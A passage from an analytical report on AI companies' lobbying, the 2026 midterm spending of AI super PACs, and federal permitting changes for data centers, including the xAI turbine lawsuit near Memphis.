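Companies also lobby through trade associations, which can take positions that no single member has to defend. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). TechNet, a broader technology association, spent $440,000 in the second quarter, and NetChoice, which represents internet companies, spent $60,000.

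These sums are small next to Meta's, but many other organizations now lobby on data centers. In *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, an E&E News report, Cama (2026) counted more than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups that lobbied on the issue between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 in the same months of 2025. They included utilities, real estate developers and labor unions. Elizabeth Whitney, who lobbies for electric cooperatives and municipal utilities, told Cama that "almost all my clients are lobbying on this".

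The count doesn't show how many participants were on the companies' side. It includes environmental groups such as the Sierra Club and Food & Water Watch, which reported spending less than $5,000. About three dozen organizations listed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill directing states to consider how to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity rates. The organizations included Meta, Google and the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities. The Data Center Coalition opposed the bill's latest version because it singled out data centers from other large power users, but the issue list alone doesn't show this.

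Outside firms provide contacts and staff that a young company lacks. Anthropic's firms include Tower 19, Continental Strategy and Fierce Government Relations, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying and legislation. Fierce assigned six lobbyists to the account, including a former policy director for Republican Representative Elise Stefanik. OpenAI has paid Miller Strategies. Some firms work for competing companies. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, and 31 of them belonged to firms that represented at least two of the six.

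AI's opponents hire these firms too. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, an amount Bloomberg Government found comparable to Nvidia's payments to outside firms.

Estimates of total AI lobbying are much less reliable than the companies' own totals. Bloomberg Government puts lobbying firms' AI-related income at almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. It searches filings for terms that include "robotics" and "smart glasses", and it can't separate AI work from other work in the same filing. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) describes a later Bloomberg Government analysis, which puts the figure for the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36 percent. That implies about $39 million in the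 first quarter of 2025, which is more than the reported record for the fourth quarter. The two analyses must have counted differently, so their figures shouldn't be joined into one trend.

Counts of AI lobbyists have a similar weakness. The consumer group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Some of this work was not new. Truthout found that large defense contractors increasingly mention AI as part of programs they already lobbied for, such as unmanned ships.

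### What the totals can show about influence

The totals are most useful for following one company over time. Anthropic's rising spending, new lobbyists and longer issue lists are good evidence that it takes Washington more seriously than it did in 2024. The totals are less useful for comparing companies because they combine spending on different issues. Meta reports one sum for all its lobbying, which covers children's online safety and privacy as well as AI and energy. Its 2025 total of $26.3 million is therefore an upper limit on its AI lobbying, and the actual amount may be much lower.

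Lobbying spending is a poor measure of success. Anthropic spent 59 percent more than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, yet in those months the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. Ben's Bites, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a firm with strong ties to the Trump administration, days after the designation. A high total can reflect weak influence, because companies hire lobbyists when they are in trouble.

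Nvidia's case better supports the view that lobbying works. The company spent at least seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, and the government reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents such changes as rewards for big spenders. Lobbying may well have helped, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also dealt with Trump personally, and the company spent less than a fifth as much as Meta. We can't separate the effect of paid lobbyists from Huang's using the filings.

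The lobbying record on data centers is mixed. A House committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act in July 2026, and the Data Center Coalition opposed the latest version. Cama suggests that lobbying was at least holding off a national moratorium on new data centers, but the idea might have failed anyway, since congressional leaders in both parties had declined to endorse it.

Evidence that a company sought particular wording would be much more informative than its spending. Issue One alleges that, during Senate negotiations, Meta tried to add a provision to the Kids Online Safety Act granting legal immunity from child safety and privacy claims. If so, investigators could compare the request with successive drafts of the bill to see whether Meta got what it wanted. The quarterly form requires Meta to name the bill, if practicable, but not to disclose the language it proposed.

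## Super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

Super PACs have to disclose more than lobbyists do. Their filings name donors and show how much each committee spent for or against each candidate, so readers can fairly easily compare the spending with election results. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks, one funded partly by OpenAI's president and the other linked to Anthropic. Meta set up its own committees, mainly to influence state politics.

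### The networks and their donors

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single federal AI standard that overrides state laws. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists the group's first backers as Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Zac Moffatt, the other leader, runs a Republican consulting firm.

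The AI super PACs copied Fairshake's method. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that method as an industry building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who want strict rules, and giving to allies and potential allies in both parties.

Nearly all the money in Leading the Future's super PACs came from two investors and one couple. Sataua reports from election filings that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and that Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million. The Brockmans separately gave $25 million to MAGA Inc.

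These filings support OpenAI's statement that it gave nothing to super PACs. The donors' combined $75 million accounts for almost all of the $75.8 million that Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology critic Molly White, had counted in the network's three super PACs by July 2026, leaving less than $1 million from everyone else. Campaign Legal Center's September report named OpenAI itself as a donor, but its earlier summary, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), had credited investors "including the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir". The filings don't cover gifts to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit.

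The nonprofit Build American AI may hold a lot of money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. That is almost twice what the super PACs had disclosed by July, though some of the difference may be unpaid pledges. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that Build American AI says it has $50 million for campaigns supporting data centers, starting in three battleground states.

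Public First, which supports stronger AI safeguards, started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation (WYSU, 2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

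The donors behind Public First's campaigning are harder to identify. By July its three super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million but spending $20.8 million. The most likely reason for the gap is timing, since super PACs report election spending within days but donations much later. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, also lists $30 million that Public First Action received from undisclosed sources.

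Anthropic's restriction on its gift probably has less effect than it appears to. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's staff and educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic can truthfully say that its money bought no campaign ads, and OpenAI that it gave nothing to a super PAC, but each company has close ties to a network that spent millions on candidates.

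Meta, by contrast, funds super PACs in its own name. The same tracker lists $45 million in a committee called American Tech Excellence and $20 million in another called META California, both dormant. It also lists Forge the Future, in Texas state races, and Making Our Tomorrow, in Illinois, and puts the four committees' combined spending at only $1.9 million. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Google and Meta back another super PAC together. According to Jenkins (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, states have led on AI regulation for the past three years, which explains Meta's interest in them.

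### From donor to advertisement

A donation to Leading the Future can pass through several organizations before it pays for an ad:

1. The donor gives to Leading the Future, which reports the gift.
2. Leading the Future transfers money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, or to American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It sent each of them $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).
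3. Think Big or American Mission pays a company for the ad and other campaign services.
4. That company appears to pay other businesses to do the work.

Public First has a similar structure, with the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

Separate party arms let the same donors fund different messages to different voters. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups ran ads in the March Illinois Democratic primaries that promised to fight Trump and only occasionally mentioned their industries. In Texas, Leading the Future had by then spent only on behalf of Republicans, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It also supported Aaron Flint, a Trump-endorsed House candidate in Montana, Fox News noted. The Brockmans therefore seem to have helped pay for anti-Trump messages in Illinois within months of giving to Trump's super PAC, which fits a narrow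 interest in AI policy better than loyalty to Trump.

On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission were hiding whom they paid. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that Think Big paid 96.8 percent of its disbursements, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission paid 94.4 percent, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. The two companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on ads. Both are registered in Delaware and list mail centers as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

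Using a new company isn't illegal in itself. Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies exist only on paper and that federal law requires a super PAC to name the businesses that actually do the work. It suggests those businesses may have wanted to avoid criticism for opposing AI rules or for working with both parties. This remains an allegation, and it concerns who received the money, since the donors to the two super PACs are known.

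### The New York 12th District primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2025 he entered a crowded primary for the Manhattan House seat that Jerrold Nadler was leaving. Leading the Future chose him as its first target that November. He was far behind the leading candidates at the time, and Weigel (2025) judged in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack had helped his campaign.

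Leading the Future had reason to target him because his defeat might discourage other legislators from writing similar laws. Public First had reason to defend him because legislators would be less afraid of an attack if they could expect help against it.

Estimates of the spending vary. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks, 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a total of at least $23 million. Fortune (2026) reports $27 million, apparently because it includes other groups that favor AI safety. In all these counts, Bores's side spent considerably more. Outside groups of every kind spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

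Some of the best-known attack ads criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use, rather than addressing AI law. However, Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of Leading the Future's backers.

Bores lost on June 23, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, without heavy spending from either network. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

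It isn't clear that the AI industry gained from this. An article reposted by Encode, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, points out that Lasher supports a moratorium on data centers and Bores does not. It quotes the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who said it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. The super PAC's election-night statement didn't name Bores and praised "strong and smart guardrails" on AI.

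The race is weak evidence of whether $8 million in attack ads can beat a candidate. Bores's side had the larger budget, and the attacks gave him publicity. He may have lost because of the ads or because voters preferred Lasher, and we can't separate the two explanations in a primary where both networks spent this much.

### The general election

Both networks spent much less after New York. They put $50.7 million into the primaries but had spent $8.5 million on the general election by the end of October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculates that about $3 million of their $59 million in direct spending, or 5 percent, went to contested general election races.

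The networks weren't short of money. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million on October 26 and finished the elections with just over $20 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge's explanation is that the networks realized how unpopular AI had become. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers near them. It makes sense for an unpopular industry to help candidates who are going to win anyway and might be grateful. Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast that the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress" who can block regulation.

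South Carolina was the big exception. Republican Darline Graham, who took over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July, said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers." American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers, spent $4.8 million supporting her, including in her primary runoff.

Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, made the money a campaign issue. She called Graham "Data Center Darline" and put up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an ad in which a group supporting Democrats said data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". A poll in late October had the two candidates tied at 48 percent. Andrews won 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent in a state that usually elects Republicans.

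The table shows how each network did in some of the closest races. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Network | What it spent | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, with Building the Future | $4.8M for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
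| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
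| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four races here, and Public First did in two of four. The two losses marked "in the primary" are debatable, since Buckhout and Marques won their nominations. In every loss, the group had backed a Republican. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, also supported losing Republicans in four Senate races.

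### Why the win rates look so good

The networks' overall records look much better than this. In July, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. One, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, and the other two had not yet had theirs. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races, with Bores the only loss.

A group can reach such a figure by backing candidates who hardly need its help. Suppose a super PAC backs 30 candidates. Twenty-five are in safe seats and win, as they would have anyway. The other five are in close races, where chance alone would produce two or three wins, but only one of them wins. The super PAC can then advertise 26 wins out of 30, or 87 percent, although it won only 20 percent of the races where its money might have mattered.

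If the group spent $100,000 on each safe seat and $2 million on each close race, $8 million of its $12.5 million total went to losing candidates.

Fairshake's record shows the same pattern. It claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Public First's record of 10 wins in 11 races needs a similar caveat. It spent between $13 million and $15 million, depending on the count, on Bores, its one losing candidate. That was at least three-fifths of what it had spent by July.

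White found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive general election races called by the morning after the election, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But crypto groups spent $64 million of that in a single race, trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Her analysis is good evidence that heavy spending by unpopular industries can fail, but much weaker evidence about AI money in particular, because the AI networks spent so little on competitive races in the fall.

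### What the money may have achieved

Most Republicans backed by either network lost in November, including Public First's own candidates in Florida and Alabama. Democrats did very well nationally, so a super PAC that supported Republicans in close races was likely to lose those races regardless of its position on AI. This weakens Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

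The backlash against data centers was still real. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that it helped fuel Democratic victories. Ballot measures are stronger evidence of the backlash than candidate races because voters didn't have to choose a party. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures. These results show opposition to data centers, not necessarily support for stricter safety rules for AI models, which is Public First's main cause.

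Leading the Future has preferred to talk about its results in the primaries. Moffatt cited "recent success" in them when the network expanded its spending in the spring, and in July its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, spoke of building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". That is a reasonable goal for a group that wants allies in Congress, and losing a few close races in November doesn't defeat it. Whether the strategy worked will depend on how those members vote on AI bills. Sam Altman was less optimistic, saying in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

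The spending could also influence legislators without changing any election result. White told NPR, in the story Michigan Public carried, that it was partly a message to other candidates. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, and every member of Congress could see the risk of opposing crypto. If Leading the Future's attack on Bores had the same effect, some legislators who were never targeted would have dropped or weakened AI bills, which would not show up in election returns or spending reports.

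Some evidence points against a strong effect of this kind. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that candidates who wanted AI safety regulation were "far from silenced". In the general election, according to Sledge, candidates were competing to look tougher on AI. Public First also made the threat less frightening, since the legislator Leading the Future attacked most heavily got more money in his defense than the super PAC spent against him.

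Candidates who speak out are the least likely to have been deterred, though, so their behavior doesn't rule out an effect on others. Politicians in low-profile state races are probably easier to scare because they have smaller budgets and Public First can't defend all of them. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million and the $65 million in Meta's two dormant committees could deter them even if the money is never spent. A useful test would track state legislators who sponsored AI safety bills before the attack on Bores and check whether those facing a well-funded AI committee became more likely to drop or weaken their bills afterward.

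## Permits, federal land and new power plants

From early 2025, AI companies asked the Trump administration for help getting permits, land and electricity for data centers, and they got much of what they wanted. The main exceptions were wind and solar power, which the administration worked against, and a federal guarantee for data center financing, which it ruled out.

### How a data center with its own gas plant gets approved

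Suppose a company wants to build a large AI data center on private farmland, with gas turbines on the same site so that it doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) is a useful guide to the approvals, though Anthropic wrote it to argue for faster ones. It lists six main kinds of permit that a developer may need before construction: land-use and environmental permits, each at the federal, state and local levels. They apply separately to the data center, the power plant and any power lines. For this project, the main steps would be:

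1. **Zoning.** Approval from the county or town can take years. Anthropic calls zoning one of the most common causes of failed energy projects, citing a survey of wind and solar developers.
2. **Air permit.** Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Under the Clean Air Act the company needs a permit before construction, usually from a state agency, through a process called New Source Review. A plant that could emit more than a set number of tons a year is a "major source" and must meet stricter pollution limits. Below that it is a "minor source", with an easier permit.
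3. **Water permits.** If the company wants to fill wetlands, it needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under the Clean Water Act, and the state has to certify that the work meets its water quality standards. The Corps also issues nationwide permits, which approve common kinds of work in advance. A site without wetlands may avoid this step.
4. **Power plant approval.** States generally require a separate approval for a plant that supplies a site directly instead of through the grid.
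5. **Federal environmental review.** The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the effects of their own major decisions before they act. It can apply if the project uses federal land, depends heavily on federal money or needs certain federal permits, such as an individual wetlands permit. Otherwise there is normally no NEPA review.

A private project can therefore often avoid NEPA altogether, although much of the argument in Washington is about that law.

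The company can apply for most of these approvals at the same time, so the slowest one determines when construction starts. If zoning takes 24 months, the air permit 12 and the wetlands permit nine, cutting zoning to 12 months would save a year, but cutting the wetlands permit to one month would save no time. Anthropic expected construction of a frontier AI data center to take another 18 to 24 months, so a site due to open in early 2028 needed its permits by 2026.

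Grid connections and equipment shortages also cause delays. According to Anthropic, new power plants typically wait four to six years to connect to the grid. That wait is a large part of the appeal of on-site gas. Equipment such as transformers is also scarce, which limits how much faster permits can help. In its October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI wrote that the wait for critical equipment often exceeded two years.

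Anthropic's main proposal for avoiding slow zoning is to build on federal land. On a Defense or Energy Department site, a developer doesn't need state or local zoning approval. It still needs a NEPA review, but federal agencies run it and the president can tell them to hurry. This saves time partly by taking the decision away from the county or town, where residents who oppose a project have the most power to stop it.

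### What the companies asked for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all discussed energy in their March 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan, with very different levels of detail. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) describes a potential lack of new energy supply as "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. It recommends transmission and permitting reform, and federal and state help to reduce the risk of investing in advanced power technology, but gives few specifics.

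Anthropic (2025) proposed a national target of 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027, faster permit reviews, and the use of federal property for power plants and data centers. By July, it estimated that the industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

OpenAI had the longest list of requests. Writing for the company, Lehane (2025) proposed "AI Economic Zones" where governments would speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors, possibly with a national security waiver from NEPA. He also wanted the government to get gas turbines and transformers to data centers sooner by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president give some orders priority over others.

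In its July report, Anthropic made its general requests specific. It asked for leases on Defense and Energy Department land, a single advance review of data centers' environmental effects, and a nationwide wetlands permit for them. It suggested that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consider letting states exempt some projects from New Source Review on national security grounds. As a last resort, it said, the president could use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect AI data centers.

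OpenAI proposed a larger buildout in its October letter. It called for the United States to add 100 GW of generating capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW it said the country had added in 2024. OpenAI wanted faster air and water permits and endorsed the SPEED Act, a House bill to shorten NEPA reviews. It also wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and it favored grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and raw materials.

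### The "backstop" dispute

Nine days after that letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would cover some of the lenders' losses if a data center project failed. Lenders would probably charge less interest in return, which matters to OpenAI because it had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centers and chips.

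Friar later said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". On November 6 Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, posted the same day that there would be no federal bailout, since other frontier companies would replace one that failed. Officials told Bloomberg the next day that a backstop was not being considered, according to *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

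Altman's denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's submission in March. In it, Lehane supported "government offtake and guarantees", along with loans and tax credits, as ways to raise enough capital for AI infrastructure. Offtake here means a promise to buy computing power. He described these as solutions the administration had already proposed, and he didn't request a guarantee for OpenAI's own sites. But he also wrote that raising capital was especially hard for newcomers competing with the hyperscalers, and OpenAI was the most prominent newcomer.

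OpenAI's critics overstated its requests too. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks that OpenAI had sought loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data center investments (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). OpenAI's October letter had requested that money for manufacturers, not data centers. OpenAI would have gained from getting equipment sooner and at lower prices, but taxpayers would not have guaranteed its debts.

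Warren's argument about the tax credit was stronger, and the credit may have been the bigger request. Congress had raised it to 35 percent that summer, so builders would get $35 billion for every $100 billion of qualifying data center spending. The credit would cost taxpayers money each time a company built a data center, even if the project succeeded, while a loan guarantee costs them money only if the borrower defaults.

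### What the administration did

The first public sign of support was Stargate's launch at the White House, which gave the project publicity and the president's approval but no permits for its sites. The project's money was to come from private investors. By October 2025 OpenAI had announced six sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin, with plans for nearly 7 GW of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

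On May 23, 2025, Trump signed several orders on nuclear power, including the White House's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). According to Anthropic's report, the most ambitious of the new goals are to add 300 GW of nuclear power by 2050 and to have regulators process reactor applications within 18 months. The orders will do little for the data centers the companies are building now. Anthropic considered new nuclear plants impractical for meeting AI's power needs in 2028.

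That spring, the Department of Energy (2025) asked for ideas about putting AI data centers on its land, with answers due by May 7, and OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals that day. In July, the AI Action Plan recommended opening federal land to data centers, adding NEPA exclusions, and creating a nationwide water permit that would not require developers to notify the Army Corps of Engineers before construction, according to FedScoop.

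Trump's order on data center permits, which he signed on the same day as the plan, made much of this an instruction to agencies. As published in the Federal Register, it defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, a tenth of a 1 GW site. A project qualifies for faster treatment if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
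- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Under the last test, any of the four secretaries can add a smaller project, so the size thresholds are less strict than they look. Factories and power plants that supply data centers can also qualify.

The order requires agencies to list their existing NEPA exclusions and help create new ones for qualifying projects. They must also presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control to trigger NEPA. A $4.9 billion federal loan to a $10 billion data center, for example, would presumably not trigger review. The Interior and Energy Departments must offer sites, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases. The law firm Pillsbury described the order and the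 Energy Department's land program as groundwork for making federal land a "strategic backbone" of AI infrastructure.

Most of the order changes very little for a company building on private farmland. It can't override zoning, and the project may never have needed a NEPA review. A shorter passage matters more to such a company because it directs the EPA to speed up permits on non-federal land as well, by changing its rules under the Clean Air Act and other laws. Almost every data center with its own gas plant needs an air permit.

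### The EPA's changes to air rules

*Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026), published by Axios, describes several steps the EPA had taken or was considering by September 2026. In May the agency proposed letting companies do more construction before they receive an air permit. It also proposed removing the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for minor sources, which would let state and local regulators decide those requirements.

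That summer the EPA issued guidance that power plants with no grid connection generally fall outside its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026) describes this as an exemption for data center power plants. The guidance is narrower, because it doesn't cover plants connected to the grid, but data centers increasingly get their power from off-grid plants.

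The table compares the main requests with what the government did. The EPA entries are as of September 2026.

| Subject | What companies asked for | What the government did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA review | OpenAI, Anthropic: exclusions for AI infrastructure | July 2025 order to list exclusions and create more | In force |
| Federal land | Anthropic, OpenAI: sites for AI infrastructure | Energy Department request for ideas; July 2025 order to offer sites | In force |
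| Wetlands | Anthropic: a nationwide permit for data centers | July 2025 order for the Army to review whether a new permit is needed | Review ordered |
| Air permits | OpenAI: faster permits, with clearer rules on when construction can start | EPA rule allowing more construction before a permit | Proposed |
| Public participation | Not among the air-permit requests in Anthropic's July report or OpenAI's October letter | EPA rule ending federal minimums for minor sources | Proposed |
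| Off-grid power plants | No specific request on acid rain rules in the same two documents | EPA guidance on the Acid Rain Program | Issued |
| Temporary turbines | xAI has operated them without a permit | EPA rule that could treat some as mobile equipment | Under consideration |
| Nuclear power | OpenAI, Anthropic: faster permits | May 2025 orders | In force |
| Public money | OpenAI: wider tax credit; loans and guarantees for manufacturers | July 2025 order for a Commerce Department support program; no "backstop" | Program ordered; tax credit needs Congress |
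| Wind and solar | OpenAI: faster permits for both, in March 2025; Anthropic: free choice of power source | Early end to tax credits; halt to five offshore wind projects | Contrary to the request |

Environmental groups object that these changes will increase pollution and give neighbors less chance to comment. Michael Gerrard, who founded Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, told Harder that Trump was attempting "a wholesale bypass of environmental law". The EPA says it is speeding up development without weakening environmental protection. The Data Center Coalition's Michele Nellenbach said faster construction and strong safeguards "are not mutually exclusive", but the group didn't answer specific questions about the changes.

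The EPA's claim is more plausible for some changes than for others. Letting construction start earlier doesn't raise a plant's emission limits, though regulators may find it harder to refuse a permit once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the site. Ending the federal minimum for public participation directly removes a protection, unless the state has its own.

In July 2026 three groups, including the Sierra Club, gave notice that they intended to sue over two Texas data center projects, alleging that companies were improperly dividing or limiting projects to get the easier minor-source permits. One permit for VoltaGrid, a power developer, limits its nitrogen oxide emissions to 49.97 tons a year, about 60 pounds below the 50-ton threshold for a major source in that area. Companies often accept a cap to stay below the threshold, and that can be legal. If the EPA's proposal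 takes effect, people living near a plant with a minor-source permit would have no federal right to comment on the permit.

### xAI's turbines near Memphis

xAI ran its turbines first and got a permit later. Between August and December 2025 it installed 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, according to the complaint that the NAACP, the civil rights organization, later filed. They power Colossus 2, a data center just across the state line in Memphis. Mississippi officials had told xAI in a letter that it could run them without an air permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile", as Rozier, in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven*, reported.

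The Clean Air Act treats mobile equipment differently from stationary power plants, but xAI's opponents say there is no such exception for turbines like the company's. The EPA seemed to agree, at least temporarily, in its January 2026 final rule on turbines, which excludes portable ones only if the agency later adopts separate standards for them. The agency also acknowledged concerns about running many temporary turbines in one place. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, published thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks after what it calls the EPA's ruling that they needed permits.

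On March 10, 2026, Mississippi gave xAI a permit for 41 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* notes that the permit came only three weeks after a contentious public hearing. The NAACP (2026) complained that a hearing was held on Election Day, nearly three hours from the affected communities. The law center appealed the permit on April 9, arguing that it relied on faulty pollution data.

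Five days later, in a separate challenge, the NAACP sued xAI in federal court over the turbines that had operated without a permit. Even if the permit is upheld on appeal and allows xAI to run turbines now, the company could still owe penalties for running them earlier.

The lawsuit seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). That is about $45 million over a full year, although the total could be higher if a court counted several violations on the same day. The $45 million is less than a tenth of the $500 million minimum for a project to qualify under Trump's order, and Colossus 2 is far above that minimum. A company in a hurry to train its next model might reasonably expect paying the fine to cost less than waiting for the permit.

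Earthjustice estimates that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to The Law Reporters' *NAACP Sues Musk's xAI, Alleging Illegal Operation of Gas Turbines in Mississippi*. The estimate is of potential rather than measured emissions, and it comes from one side in the case. Even a tenth of that amount would be more than three times VoltaGrid's cap in Texas.

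In May the NAACP asked the judge to stop the turbines and said that xAI had kept adding more (Lotshaw, *NAACP Urges Miss. Judge To Turn Off XAI Gas Turbines*, 2026). In June xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the NAACP lacked standing to sue. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, with support from Mississippi's governor and a Pentagon AI official (Mississippi Today, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026).

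The court has since rejected the administration's attempt to end the case, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. The ruling lets the suit continue but doesn't establish that xAI broke the law. xAI can point out that the state told it no permit was needed. The EPA may also change the rule in xAI's favor. An environmental lawyer told Axios in September that the agency was hurrying to write a rule that could treat some temporary turbines as mobile, though a new rule might not excuse what xAI did in 2025.

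### Wind, solar and the permitting talks

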